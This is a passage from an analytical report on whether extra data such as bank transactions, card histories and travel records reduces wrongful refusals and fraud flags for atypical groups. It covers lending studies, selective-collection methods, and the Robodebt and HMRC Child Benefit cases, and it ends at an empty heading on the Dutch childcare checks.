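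Later studies disagree about whether better models can help without new data. Zhao and Cochran list one study in which machine learning widened some gaps between groups, another in which it made little difference because the credit files contained too little information, and a third in which it substantially increased access to credit. Their own results support the view that better models can help. With a standard statistical model, the AUC was 0.846 for Black and Hispanic people and 0.870 for white people. A machine-learning model that used the same credit files cut the gap from about 0.025 to 0.014, and adding bank-account data cut it only a little further, to 0.012. But their sample included only people who had obtained credit, while Blattner and Nelson's also included people who had been refused.

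### What a bank account adds

Bank-account data, which lenders call cash-flow data, is the most developed attempt to supplement thin credit files. With the applicant's permission, a company called a data aggregator copies the account history from the bank. In Zhao and Cochran's study, the data listed each transaction's date, amount, type and bank-statement description. The aggregator had sorted the transactions into 64 categories, such as salary, rent and loan payments. The histories covered up to three years and included savings accounts, prepaid cards and accounts reserved for medical spending.

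FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, published the study in July 2025 with funding from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. About 425,000 people in the sample had opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019, and the researchers recorded who defaulted within a year. They then simulated which of these people a lender would have approved using various models. The table shows the results for a cautious lender that accepts a predicted default risk of up to 3%.

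| Group | Approved: standard model, credit file | Approved: machine learning, credit file | Approved: machine learning, credit file and bank data | Share of eventual defaulters approved, before and after adding bank data to machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 65.2% | 67.7% | 68.2% | 11.2% → 11.8% |
| Black and Hispanic | 56.7% | 60.2% | 60.7% | 10.7% → 9.9% |
| White | 69.0% | 71.5% | 71.9% | 12.7% → 13.6% |
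| Income up to $51,000 | 40.3% | 43.0% | 42.0% | 5.9% → 5.4% |
| Income above $51,000 | 69.9% | 72.3% | 73.1% | 13.4% → 14.4% |
| Recent serious arrears | 8.5% | 13.1% | 15.0% | 1.6% → 2.7% |

A better model of the existing credit file raised approvals for Black and Hispanic people by 3.5 points, and adding bank data raised them by another half point. The bank data helped people with recent arrears more, since a steady income now can offset a missed payment last year.

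Among low-income people, the bank data increased wrong refusals. Approvals fell by about nine people in every 1,000. About 5% of the low-income people in the sample defaulted, and at that rate the extra data would have stopped less than one additional defaulter per 1,000, so at least eight of the nine people who lost approval would have repaid. The likely reason is that a credit file leaves out income. A model that uses only the file gives a poor applicant the same score as a richer one with the same borrowing record. Bank data shows which applicants are poor, and because poorer people defaulted more often (5.0%, compared with 1.8% of the rest), the model predicts a higher risk for them. The predictions become more accurate on average, but more poor people who would have repaid end up above the lender's risk limit.

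These results exclude people without a credit score, who have the most to gain. The data included only about 2,000 of them, and about 3,000 people who had a score but no more than two accounts. Both groups were too small for reliable results. A model that used bank data alone reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary credit score, so it could plausibly help someone who has no score. Zhao and Cochran suggest that as many as 40 million adults with little credit history could get a score this way. That number is based on the CFPB's superseded estimates for 2010, and the corrected count for 2020 is only about 32 million people without a score in total.

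*Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning*, a working paper on a large online lender in Mexico, found that purchases through a delivery app predicted repayment well for borrowers with no credit history. *Sharpening the Focus* (Howell and Matsumoto, 2025) analysed more than 38,000 small-business loans from two online lenders and found that cash-flow data helped lenders judge young firms and owners short of money more accurately. In both cases the lenders started with very little information, which is when one would expect extra detail to help most.

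### What a bank statement gives away

To predict repayment, a lender mainly needs to know whether money comes in regularly and how much is left at the end of the month. The transactions that show this also reveal much else about the customer. A monthly donation may name a mosque or a synagogue, and card payments may name a fertility clinic, a psychiatrist or a pharmacy. A transfer abroad on every payday suggests where the customer's family lives, and regular payments between two people suggest a relationship. Transactions also reveal information about the person at the other end, who has not applied for a loan or agreed to share their data.

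Deleting the revealing entries would not work for atypical groups, since a payment such as a remittance may both identify a migrant and explain their unusual balance. But a lender could receive a few summaries, such as average income and the lowest monthly balance, without seeing any transaction descriptions. Zhao and Cochran used features calculated from the transactions in their models, but they don't report how much accuracy a short list of harmless summaries would have kept.

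Data are also used beyond the original request. The bureau had matched the aggregator's customers to their credit files through scrambled identifiers and compiled the dataset for companies that develop credit scores. For the comparison by ethnicity, it supplied a separate file that sorted people into about 14 inferred categories, including Jewish and Middle Eastern. A company that trades in credit data can therefore hold a guess about an applicant's background even though the lender may be forbidden to ask about it.

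Asking applicants for permission to see their data protects them only if they can refuse without being penalised. Suppose a lender can't tell apart five applicants whose true default risks are 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, so it treats each as a 5% risk. The two safest gain by sharing their bank data. The other three now average 7%, so the applicant with a 5% risk gains by sharing too. That leaves an average of 8%, so the applicant with a 7% risk also shares. The lender then assumes that anyone who doesn't share is a 9% risk. A very safe applicant who wants to hide payments to a clinic must either reveal them or be treated as a 9% risk.

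Refusing to share data can lower an applicant's score even if the lender doesn't intend to punish anyone. Once most safe applicants have shared their data, those who haven't are riskier on average, and a model fitted to recent loans will score them lower. To avoid penalising refusal, a lender would have to score people who refuse as it would have if nobody had shared, and accept the losses.

### Who may ask about race and sex

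The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires US mortgage lenders to record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, and much of this data is made public. For most other consumer loans, including credit cards, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the CFPB's Regulation B, which implements it, generally forbid lenders to ask for this information.

Researchers can use the mortgage records to compare refusals across groups, and Blattner and Nelson used them to check their guesses about race against what borrowers had reported. With credit cards and car loans, a lender that wants to know whether it wrongly refuses Black applicants more often has to guess which applicants are Black. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) note in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* that fear of re-identification has kept credit scores out of the mortgage data. An outsider can therefore see that a lender refuses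 one group more often, but can't check whether the applicants' scores explain it.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, tested what such bans do. They trained models on public data about more than 300,000 borrowers from an online lender and simulated three legal regimes:

- The lender may collect gender and use it in decisions, as in Singapore.
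- It may collect gender but not use it to train or run the models that decide on individuals, as in the European Union.
- It may neither collect nor use gender, as in the United States outside mortgages.

The American regime substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profits. *AI Bias*, from Queen's University's Smith School of Business, summarises a simulation in which allowing lenders to use gender cut women's rejection rates by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged.

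Women in the data repaid more reliably than men with similar records, but men often had other strengths, such as longer work experience. Most borrowers were men, so a model built without gender mainly fitted them. Removing gender also changed which other facts the developers' procedure selected, because some are useful only in combination with gender.

This can be consistent with Blattner and Nelson's finding that separate models for each group gained almost nothing, because they measured how well a score ranks people within a group. If a model underrates every woman by the same amount, the ranking among women and its AUC don't change, but the lender refuses too many of them. A group label can correct that kind of error, but it can't add information to a sparse credit history.

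The results for gender also don't necessarily apply to ethnicity or disability. A lender can usually infer an applicant's sex from a first name, so recording it often reveals little new. Kelley and colleagues found that guessing gender reduced discrimination more than rebalancing the training data, with almost no loss of accuracy. Recording ethnicity reveals more, so the case for collecting it would need evidence of a comparable gain. At a minimum, Kelley and colleagues recommend that firms be allowed to collect such data to measure discrimination, and be held accountable for how they use it.

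### The American rules at the end of 2026

Two changes to Regulation B in 2026 reduced the pressure to find unequal errors and the data for finding them. One concerns disparate impact, a legal doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately hurts a protected group and the lender could reasonably have met its business need in a less harmful way. On April 22, the CFPB issued a final rule removing disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21. According to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using the doctrine in supervision and enforcement.

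Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, and KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes that the mortgage disclosure law, the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged. But federal law now gives a credit-card lender less reason to check whether its model wrongly refuses many more creditworthy migrants. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on May 27 to overturn the rule. Their suit did not ask the court to suspend the rule before July 21, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

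The other change affects small-business loans, where Congress had made an exception to the ban on asking. Lenders were to report on applications from small firms, including the race, ethnicity and sex of the main owners. Under the version KPMG describes, lenders must report only if they make at least 1,000 such loans a year, up from 100, for two years in a row, and none has to start before January 1, 2028. The CFPB also dropped the questions about whether the owners are LGBTQI+, why the lender refused an application and what price it charged.

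Dropping the question about LGBTQI+ owners protects people who could be harmed if their answers leaked, but privacy is a weaker argument for dropping the reasons for refusal. Lenders will still record the owner's ethnicity, which is more sensitive, while the data will no longer show whether they refused the firm for weak revenue, a short credit history or another reason that better information might have corrected.

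## Can extra data be asked only of the people who need it?

A lender that asks every applicant for bank statements learns a lot about people it could already have assessed from their credit files. Selective collection means asking for extra data only from people whose cases the system cannot yet decide with confidence. Far fewer people then give up extra data, but most of those asked are people who look unusual.

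### Asking after a flag

In the worked example, the system flags anyone who scores above 2, which includes 9.1% of honest people in the atypical group, about 451 of 4,950. Suppose one more fact about each person, such as the reason for regular transfers abroad, reduced the standard deviation of the group's scores from 1.5 to 1.2. The threshold would then be 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 standard deviations above the average, and the false positive rate would fall to 4.8%, or about 237 people. Collecting this fact from all 5,000 people in the group would prevent about 215 wrong flags, or one for about every 23 people asked.

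The operator could instead ask only the people it has already flagged, who are 451 honest people and at most 50 fraudsters. This reduces wrong flags by at least as much as asking the whole group, because asking everyone also creates new ones. A few honest people score below 2 only because measurement noise favoured them, and they cross the threshold once the operator learns more about them. If the noise that the new fact removes is unrelated to the rest of the score, the fact clears about 289 of the 451 people either way, but asking everyone also flags about 74 honest people who were not flagged before. Asking only the flagged people therefore requires data from fewer than two people for each wrong flag removed.

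Questioning only the people flagged by the first scores leaves some fraud undetected. If those scores flag 60% of fraudsters, they miss 20 of the 50 in the atypical group, and the answers from the 481 people questioned won't expose those 20. Some of the 30 who are flagged may also avoid detection by giving a false explanation. The operator could question some of the missed fraudsters by lowering the score that triggers a question from 2 to 1.5, but that would raise the number of honest people questioned across both groups from about 2,590 to about 7,070.

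The method also depends on what happens when a customer is flagged. If the bank freezes the account before asking for extra data, an honest customer has already suffered much of the harm.

### Questions that stop when the case is clear

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) was the first thorough treatment of this idea in fairness research. Its aim was to equalise error rates between groups. Moving one group's threshold can equalise one kind of error, but it changes the other kind too. The leading method for matching both was to make random decisions about some members of the group that the system predicted better. This does nothing for the group with more errors, and Noriega-Campero and colleagues objected that it also ignores information the operator already holds and harms people at random instead of those whose cases are most doubtful.

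Their alternative is to learn more about the people who are harder to classify. If bᵢ is the number of facts collected about person i, the average of bᵢ over everyone must stay below a fixed budget. One version of the method sets a budget for each group, so that an agency might record 10 facts about each urban household and 20 about each rural one. It needs everyone's group label. The other version sets the budget person by person:

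1. The model estimates the probability of the outcome from the facts already in hand.
2. If the probability falls below a lower limit or above an upper limit, the questions stop and the operator decides.
3. Otherwise the operator collects one more fact. It is either the next on a fixed ranking or the one that the model expects to change this person's probability most.
4. The process repeats until the probability crosses a limit, the facts run out or further answers no longer improve confidence.

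The model has to work with incomplete answers. Noriega-Campero and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Where a tree splits on a fact that nobody has collected, the calculation follows both branches and takes a weighted average of the results.

The largest test used a 2016 survey of 70,305 Mexican households, with 183 recorded features. The task was to predict which households fell below the official poverty line, as 36% did. Social programmes use such predictions to decide who is eligible. Urban households were easier to classify than rural ones. The other tests used census records for about 49,000 people and data on 1,000 German credit applicants and 906 heart patients.

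On the poverty and census data, the researchers compared group budgets with randomised decisions that used the same average number of facts. Both methods kept the scores calibrated, meaning that among people with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% had the outcome. Both methods equalised one kind of error between the groups, but group budgets led to substantially fewer errors of either kind in both groups. When the researchers tried to equalise both kinds of error at once, budgets did better than randomisation over most of the range in the poverty, credit and heart data, and individual budgets tended to do better than group budgets. On the census data, no split of the budget could equalise both kinds of error.

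These are early results from ordinary prediction tasks, not fraud detection. The training data had to contain every fact about every person, so the method did not reduce what the households in that data had to disclose. It also treated all facts as equally burdensome to reveal. Noriega-Campero and colleagues left privacy costs to future work.

A model can also be confident and wrong, which makes oversight harder. It may give an honest migrant a 95% probability of fraud at the first step because their payments resemble past fraud, and the procedure would then stop without asking anything. High confidence is a good reason to clear somebody without questions, but a poor reason to penalise them that way. An overseer who wants to correct wrong flags should therefore drop the upper limit, at which the procedure stops and flags somebody, and ask before every adverse decision.

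### How few facts are enough?

Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, took up the privacy side. They looked for the smallest set of sensitive facts that settles each person's case, which they call a core feature set. A set of revealed facts qualifies if, whatever the unrevealed facts turn out to be,

Pr(the model's decision is y) ≥ 1 − δ

for some decision y, where δ is the chance of error that the operator will accept.

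Their example is a lender that approves an applicant when Job − 0.5 × Location + 0.5 × Income is at least 0, with every fact on a scale from −1 to 1. The lender already knows the applicant's job. If Job is 1, the total cannot fall below 0, so the lender can approve without asking anything else. If Job is −0.9, the total could be as high as 0.1, so the lender cannot decide yet. If the applicant then reveals a Location of 1, the total cannot exceed −0.9, and the lender can refuse without learning the applicant's income.

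The method chooses each question by calculating which fact would, on average, remove the most uncertainty about the decision, given the answers so far. On a credit dataset, many people needed to reveal nothing beyond what the lender already knew, and most needed to reveal at most two sensitive facts. Across the tests, some people could reveal as little as 10% of their information with no loss of accuracy.

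That accuracy is the accuracy of the model with all the facts. If the full model misjudges atypical people, the shorter questionnaire will misjudge them too. Setting δ above zero may add to the problem, because the method then estimates a person's unrevealed facts from the patterns in everyone's data. Those estimates are likely to be worst for people who don't fit the patterns, so the questions may stop too soon for them. With δ at zero and a simple weighted sum like the lender's, the guarantee needs no such estimate. An overseer worried about atypical people therefore has reason to prefer a δ of zero, even though it requires more answers.

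Another successor, *Fairness Without Harm* (2024), applies selective collection to the training data. Earlier methods for choosing which extra records to collect required a group label on each one, which increased the risk of a leak. This method needs group labels only for a small validation set, a sample that developers hold back to check the model.

### When questions and loans share a budget

Asking people for more data costs money and reduces their privacy. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2020) models a lender that pays for checks and loans from the same budget, so each extra check leaves less to lend.

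In their example, 13 people apply to a lender that has $2,000. Each loan costs $400, and checking an applicant costs $50. Five applicants have full credit histories, and lending to any one of them brings an expected social benefit of $750. The other eight have no history. Half of them would bring a benefit of $1,000 and half would bring none, so an unchecked loan to one of them brings $500 on average. Without checks, the lender lends to the five people with histories, for a total expected benefit of $3,750. If it spends $400 checking the other eight, it can expect to find four good borrowers and have enough left to lend to all of them, for an expected benefit of $4,000.

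Total benefit rises, but some benefit is transferred away from the five people with full histories, none of whom now gets a loan. In this example, loans without checks return $1.88 of benefit for each dollar spent. Checks and the loans that follow them return more than that only if a check costs less than about $67.

The lender should generally check people near the margin, whose answers could change the decision. Cai and colleagues proved that the best policy lends to everyone whose estimated benefit exceeds a threshold, which may differ by group, and that a linear program can find whom to check for any given thresholds. They tested this on the German credit data, treating the 28% of people who did not own their home as the group with little known about them. When at least $50,000 of the benefit had to come from loans to that group, the total benefit was $102,000 without checks and $119,000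 with them. These figures assume a benefit of $1,000 from each borrower who repays and a loss of $200 from each who defaults, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real lending. In their simulations, checks helped little where they were expensive and revealed little.

### The objection about unequal surveillance

Researchers who support active fairness usually count the extra data as a benefit to the group that supplies it. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) explains why it can be one. The recorded facts may not separate good cases from bad ones well in a disadvantaged group. For instance, if two equally common types of people have scores that follow bell curves with averages 3 apart and a standard deviation of 1, the best rule misclassifies 6.7% of them. A new feature that halved the variance would cut this to 1.7%. The paper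 derives a condition under which more features increase the separation for one group, while the other group's data and results stay the same.

Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, objected that this takes more data from the people whom the state and companies already watch most. Data collection is a form of surveillance, and US authorities have a long history of tracking Black activists, Japanese Americans during the Second World War, Muslims since 2001 and Latino immigrants. Collecting more data only from such groups puts the burden of correcting the system on them, when it already works for everyone else. Cooper thought this might be tolerable in healthcare but would almost certainly be unfair in mortgage decisions.

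Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, extended the objection to the whole field of active fairness. They pointed out that a later version of the method did account for the burden of collecting each fact, but treated that burden as the same for everyone. A question about gender identity burdens a transgender person more than anyone else. They suggested treating surveillance as a constraint, so that researchers first ask how much of it is tolerable for a given gain in fairness. The answer may be none, or a small set of very informative facts.

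The objection is strongest against collecting data from a whole group, which in the worked example means 5,000 people, more than 4,500 of whom had not been flagged. The objection is weaker against questions that follow a flag, because a flagged person already faces an investigation or a refusal. If answering one question ends the investigation, the person may be less exposed than before. But this holds only if the question replaces other scrutiny, and if the operator doesn't keep the answer and use it to justify more scrutiny.

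One option is to question people based on how uncertain their classification is, never on their group. The operator in the example would question everyone who scores above 2, at most about 3,590 people. This requires no group labels, and majority members would supply most of the answers. But honest atypical people would still be four times as likely as honest majority members to be questioned.

Another reply is to compensate people for answering. In Cai and colleagues' example, a check costs the lender $50 and is worthwhile up to about $67, so the lender could pay each person checked nearly $17 and still benefit from checking. Paying people acknowledges that answering is a burden, but it can't undo a leak, and people short of money will find it harder to refuse. A benefit the person wants, such as a quick release of their account, may be fairer than cash.

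### Should everyone answer the same questions?

The simplest reply is to ask everybody, as recruiters do when they ask every candidate the same questions. In the worked example, this would mean collecting data from 100,000 people, or about 465 people for each wrong flag removed in the atypical group. Asking everybody also conflicts with data minimisation, the legal principle that an organisation should collect only the data its purpose requires.

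Rastegarpanah, Crovella and Gummadi (2020), in *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs*, showed that the conflict is a general one. They defined three conditions:

- **Equal disclosure:** the facts used about each person have the same total privacy cost. In the strictest version, they are the same facts.
- **Minimal disclosure:** dropping any of the facts used about a person would make the prediction for that person less accurate.
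- **Equal accuracy:** the prediction is equally likely to be right for everyone.

They proved that even the most accurate possible classifier cannot be guaranteed to meet all three, unless it uses no facts about anyone. The proof is an example with four people, recast here as bank customers:

| Customer | Transfers abroad | Late-night payments | Truth | Facts that settle the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
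| A | 0 | 0 | Honest | Late-night payments |
| B | 0 | 1 | Honest | Late-night payments |
| C | 0 | 3 | Fraudster | Both |
| D | 2 | 3 | Honest | Transfers abroad |

If the bank looks only at late-night payments, it is certain about A and B, but C and D look alike and it can only guess. If it looks only at transfers abroad, it is certain about D, but A, B and C look alike and its best guess is right two times in three. It is equally accurate for everyone only if it has both facts, but then A, B and D have each revealed one fact that the bank did not need.

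Rastegarpanah and colleagues then tested 18 public datasets and found the conflict in all of them. They required exactly equal accuracy for every individual, which hardly any real data could satisfy, so the finding is less striking than it sounds. An operator willing to accept roughly equal error rates between groups has more room to avoid the conflict. The result still shows that selective collection gives up equal disclosure, because it keeps disclosure small and evens out accuracy by letting some people reveal more than others.

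### How payment systems cut false alarms

Banks and payment companies check card payments in a fraction of a second, and they have long used a form of selective collection. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) describes early systems that flagged payments by simple rules, such as whether the payment was large or came from a foreign country. The bank then blocked a flagged payment or asked the customer to confirm it. Such rules flag travellers and migrants by design. According to a 2015 industry report cited in the paper, only one in five payments declared fraudulent was fraudulent, and about one customer in six had had a valid payment declined in the past year.

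Wedge and colleagues used about 900 million transactions from the Spanish bank BBVA. They calculated more than 200 features for each payment, many of them from the card's own past, such as its average payment, the usual time between payments, and the number of countries and currencies it had been used in. Features based on a card's past help atypical people because they compare each payment with the customer's own habits instead of the majority's. For example, a payment at 3 a.m. looks suspicious for most people but normal for a night worker whose card has a long record of such payments.

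The test covered 1.852 million payments, and the researchers set the thresholds to give more weight to large payments:

| System | Honest payments flagged | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 |
| New model, facts about the payment only | 214,705 | 4,607 |
| New model, with the card's history | 133,254 | 4,729 |

False alarms fell by 54% in total. Slightly less than half of that reduction came from the new model, which, like BBVA's system, used only facts about the payment itself. The rest came from adding the card's history. As with credit files, a better model of the data already collected is worth trying first, but here the additional data also made a large difference.

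The researchers did not run the system live. They tested only cards that had suffered at least one fraud, so fraud was far more common in the sample than in ordinary payments. They found that the historical features could be up to 35 days old without reducing the share of flags that were correct, although the bank would save about €67,000 less on the test payments. A bank could therefore calculate summaries once a month and keep the full record away from the system that scores payments.

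Newer systems use much more history. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the payment company Ant International that combines the past payments of the user, the card and the device with a map of connections between users. In a live trial from June to October 2026, the company capped interventions at 0.5% of payments. The 0.5% of payments that the new model ranked riskiest included 29.8% of those that turned out to be bad, compared with 7.4% for an older model. Overall losses were 38% lower.

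Nearly all of that gain was in catching fraud. If 1,000 payments in a million are fraudulent, then with 5,000 interventions the new model would catch about 298 of them and stop 4,702 honest payments. The older model would catch 74 and stop 4,926. The company would catch four times as much fraud but stop only about 5% fewer honest payments. To pass the benefit of the extra data on to honest customers, it would have to intervene less often.

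Companies also use these histories for other purposes. *PRAGMA* (2026), a model from the online bank Revolut, uses one representation of customers' banking histories for fraud detection, credit scoring, product recommendations and predictions of how much each customer will be worth. In *TREASURE* (2025), Visa reports that its model more than doubled the detection of abnormal behaviour compared with the systems in use, and that numerical summaries of customers' spending habits also improved recommendations. A customer who accepts monitoring to have fewer payments declined may not have agreed to the use of their data for marketing.

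### Extra identity checks

Instead of refusing a payment that looks risky, a bank can ask the customer to approve it in an app or enter a code from a text message. Ordinary payments go through without interruption. This kind of selective collection requires very little extra data. The bank only needs to know whether the person paying is the cardholder, so a customer paying from Lagos doesn't have to explain the trip.

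This approach spares people extra questions but still monitors every customer, because the system scores every payment to decide whom to ask. For each payment, Ant International's system retrieves the histories of the user, card and device. Customers with new cards, including recent migrants, have little history and will probably face more checks. People who share a phone, or who have changed numbers after moving, may fail a check they should pass.

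Identity checks also work poorly when the suspicion is about the customer's own conduct. If a bank suspects a customer of money laundering, proof of identity doesn't resolve the suspicion, and the customer may have to explain where the money came from.

### Who is stopped most often?

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) notes that customers from countries with more fraud may face more frequent checks purely because of where they are. Such differences in base rates raise false positive rates even when the scores are accurate. Pombal and colleagues point out that banks watch their overall false positive rate because honest customers who are blocked may leave. In the account-opening data behind *FairGBM* (2022), a large European bank's limit was to wrongly block at most 5% of legitimate applicants. Such a limit does little for a small group. The system in the worked example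 is well within the limit, wrongly flagging 2.6% of all honest people, but it wrongly flags 9.1% of honest atypical people.

Evidence on particular groups is scarce. Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) describe *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* as the first published audit of bias in models that check transactions. They used two sets of simulated card payments and set the threshold to give five false alarms for each fraud caught. The models detected similar shares of fraud for men and women, but had different false positive rates for the two groups.

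That difference was easy to miss because the rates were low. If the system wrongly stops 0.2% of one group's payments and 0.3% of another's, the gap is only 0.1 percentage points, but the second group is stopped 50% more often. Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore divided each gap by the larger of the two rates, which made the bias visible. Removing gender from the model did not reduce the bias, probably because other features acted as proxies for gender. Since the customers were simulated, the audit can't show whether real banks stop men or women more often.

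Rates per payment also understate the effect on a person. Somebody who makes 500 payments a year can expect one wrong stop a year if the chance is 0.2% per payment, and four if it is 0.8%. A declined payment for groceries or medicine does more harm than one for a luxury.

A bank would need group labels to repeat the audit on real customers, but privacy rules often prevent it from obtaining them. Some corrections need no new data. *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (2022) sets a separate threshold for each country in an online fraud detector, and a payment company generally knows a customer's country already. The company usually has no record of ethnicity or disability, so it can't correct error rates for those groups in the same way.

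## What happened when welfare agencies used more data to find fraud?

Welfare agencies can match records that banks cannot obtain, including tax returns, border crossings and nationality. They also have more power over the people they flag, because a family whose benefit stops may miss the rent, while a bank customer whose payment fails can try another card. Agencies in several countries have used such records to look for fraud and wrongly accused large numbers of people. Inquiries, auditors and journalists then worked out how many of these errors came from poor data and whether better data would have prevented them.

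### Averaged income in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Many Australian benefits fall as earnings rise, so claimants reported their earnings every fortnight. The agency compared these reports with the tax office's record of each person's earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. Services Australia, which now pays the benefits, confirms that when a difference went unexplained, the agency calculated a debt from average earnings.

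The royal commission of inquiry described the calculation in a passage quoted by Self-Employed Australia, a campaign group. The agency divided the total pay an employer had declared evenly among the fortnights under review. If the average was more than the claimant could earn in a fortnight before losing benefit, the agency assumed an overpayment and raised a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stops work to study and claims a student benefit for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit. Her earnings for the year total A$26,000, which the agency averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight, the agency concludes that it overpaid her by A$300 in each of 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for A$3,900 that she does not owe.

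This is roughly what happened to Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee's report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors.

Robodebt's income averaging assumed that people on benefits earn a steady wage all year, but irregular earnings were the norm among claimants who worked. Peter Whiteford, who analysed claimants' records for the royal commission, gives the figures in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, as did about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5 to 10% of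 those on parenting payments. Of those without a stable income, more than 80% had fortnights when their income differed from their average by over A$200.

Fortnightly payslips would have corrected the error. The agency already held fortnightly figures that claimants had reported, but it let a less detailed record override them. It then left people to find old payslips themselves, and APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Someone who had worked for several employers, or for one that had since closed, would have found it harder to disprove a debt than someone with one long-standing job.

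Under the court order in Amato's case, quoted by barnoldlaw (2022), averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

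Australian employers now report each payment of wages to the tax office, and Services Australia uses these reports to fill in claimants' income. The reports remove the need to average income, but they also give the state a running record of when and how much almost every employee is paid, including people who never claim a benefit.

### Incomplete travel records in the United Kingdom

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose the benefit, but they may not have to confirm their eligibility until the child turns 16, so wrong payments can continue for years. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to check claimants against airline passenger records and identify those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

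*HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the gaps in these records. The records listed people who intended to fly, so a family that cancelled a trip could appear to have left. They covered only flights, so anyone who flew out and returned by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear to have stayed away. People in Northern Ireland often fly home to Ireland and cross the land border, so they also looked like emigrants.

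HMRC knew about the main weaknesses. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked its Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct tax from wages, and dropped anyone who still had a UK job. HMRC expected to use experienced staff for the full rollout, but they were not available in time. The temporary staff could not do the check reliably, so HMRC moved it to the end of the process. Between August and October 2025 it opened 23,794 enquiries. In each case it immediately stopped the family's payments, then asked for proof of residence.

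| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%), before HMRC contacted them | 5,327 (22%), after their payments had stopped |
| Cleared after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Later decisions raised the number of eligible families to about 14,400, or 61% of the closed cases, according to a September letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). Dunton (2026), in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, gives more than 8,000, which seems to leave out the families the PAYE check cleared. The Detail, which exposed the errors with the Guardian, gave an earlier figure of more than 17,000 in *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families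 wrongly targeted*.

The worst results were in Northern Ireland, where Marks reports that 744 of the 826 families investigated (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. This is an example of measurement noise, because the same record described one group's journeys much less accurately than another's.

HMRC used wage records it already held to clear more than a third of the eligible families. The rest had to supply new evidence, some of it very private. Families who had travelled outside the European Economic Area (EEA) had to send three months of bank statements, travel bookings, a letter from the child's school or nursery, and a medical document such as a patient summary or vaccination record. Those who had travelled within the EEA, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with 73 questions, 27 of them about the claimant's partner. Within weeks HMRC let people confirm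 their eligibility by telephone without documents. The auditors thought this probably lowered the standard of proof, so some families counted as eligible may not have been.

The PAYE check also cannot clear self-employed people or parents without a job, so the burden of proof shifts to them. In the pilot, HMRC used the check but still stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families out of the 200,000 whose records it had shared, or 0.7%. At that rate, a search of all 6.9 million families would wrongly stop payments to about 49,000.

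HMRC also used more travel data in the rollout than in the pilot. The Home Office search covered five years of journeys instead of one, and HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had started. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question parents about an absence that ended before their child was born. As with the coincidences in Pollanen's surveillance example, more history gave each family more chances to look suspicious without explaining anything.

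When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it restored the PAYE check and added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. Since no such record covers the Irish land border, it excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. It also stopped asking for school and medical letters, and gave people a month to reply before stopping their payments. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The auditors had no good measure of how much distress each change prevented, but waiting for a reply before stopping payments requires no extra data.

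The auditors could not establish whether the errors fell more heavily on particular ethnic groups or nationalities. HMRC had noted beforehand that women, minority ethnic groups and foreign nationals are over-represented among Child Benefit claimants. It could not extract the number of people who had received the longer form. The auditors recommended that HMRC analyse how the risk of fraud and error varies between groups of claimants, although this would help it with targeting more than with identifying the people it wrongly flags.

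### Nationality in the Dutch childcare checks

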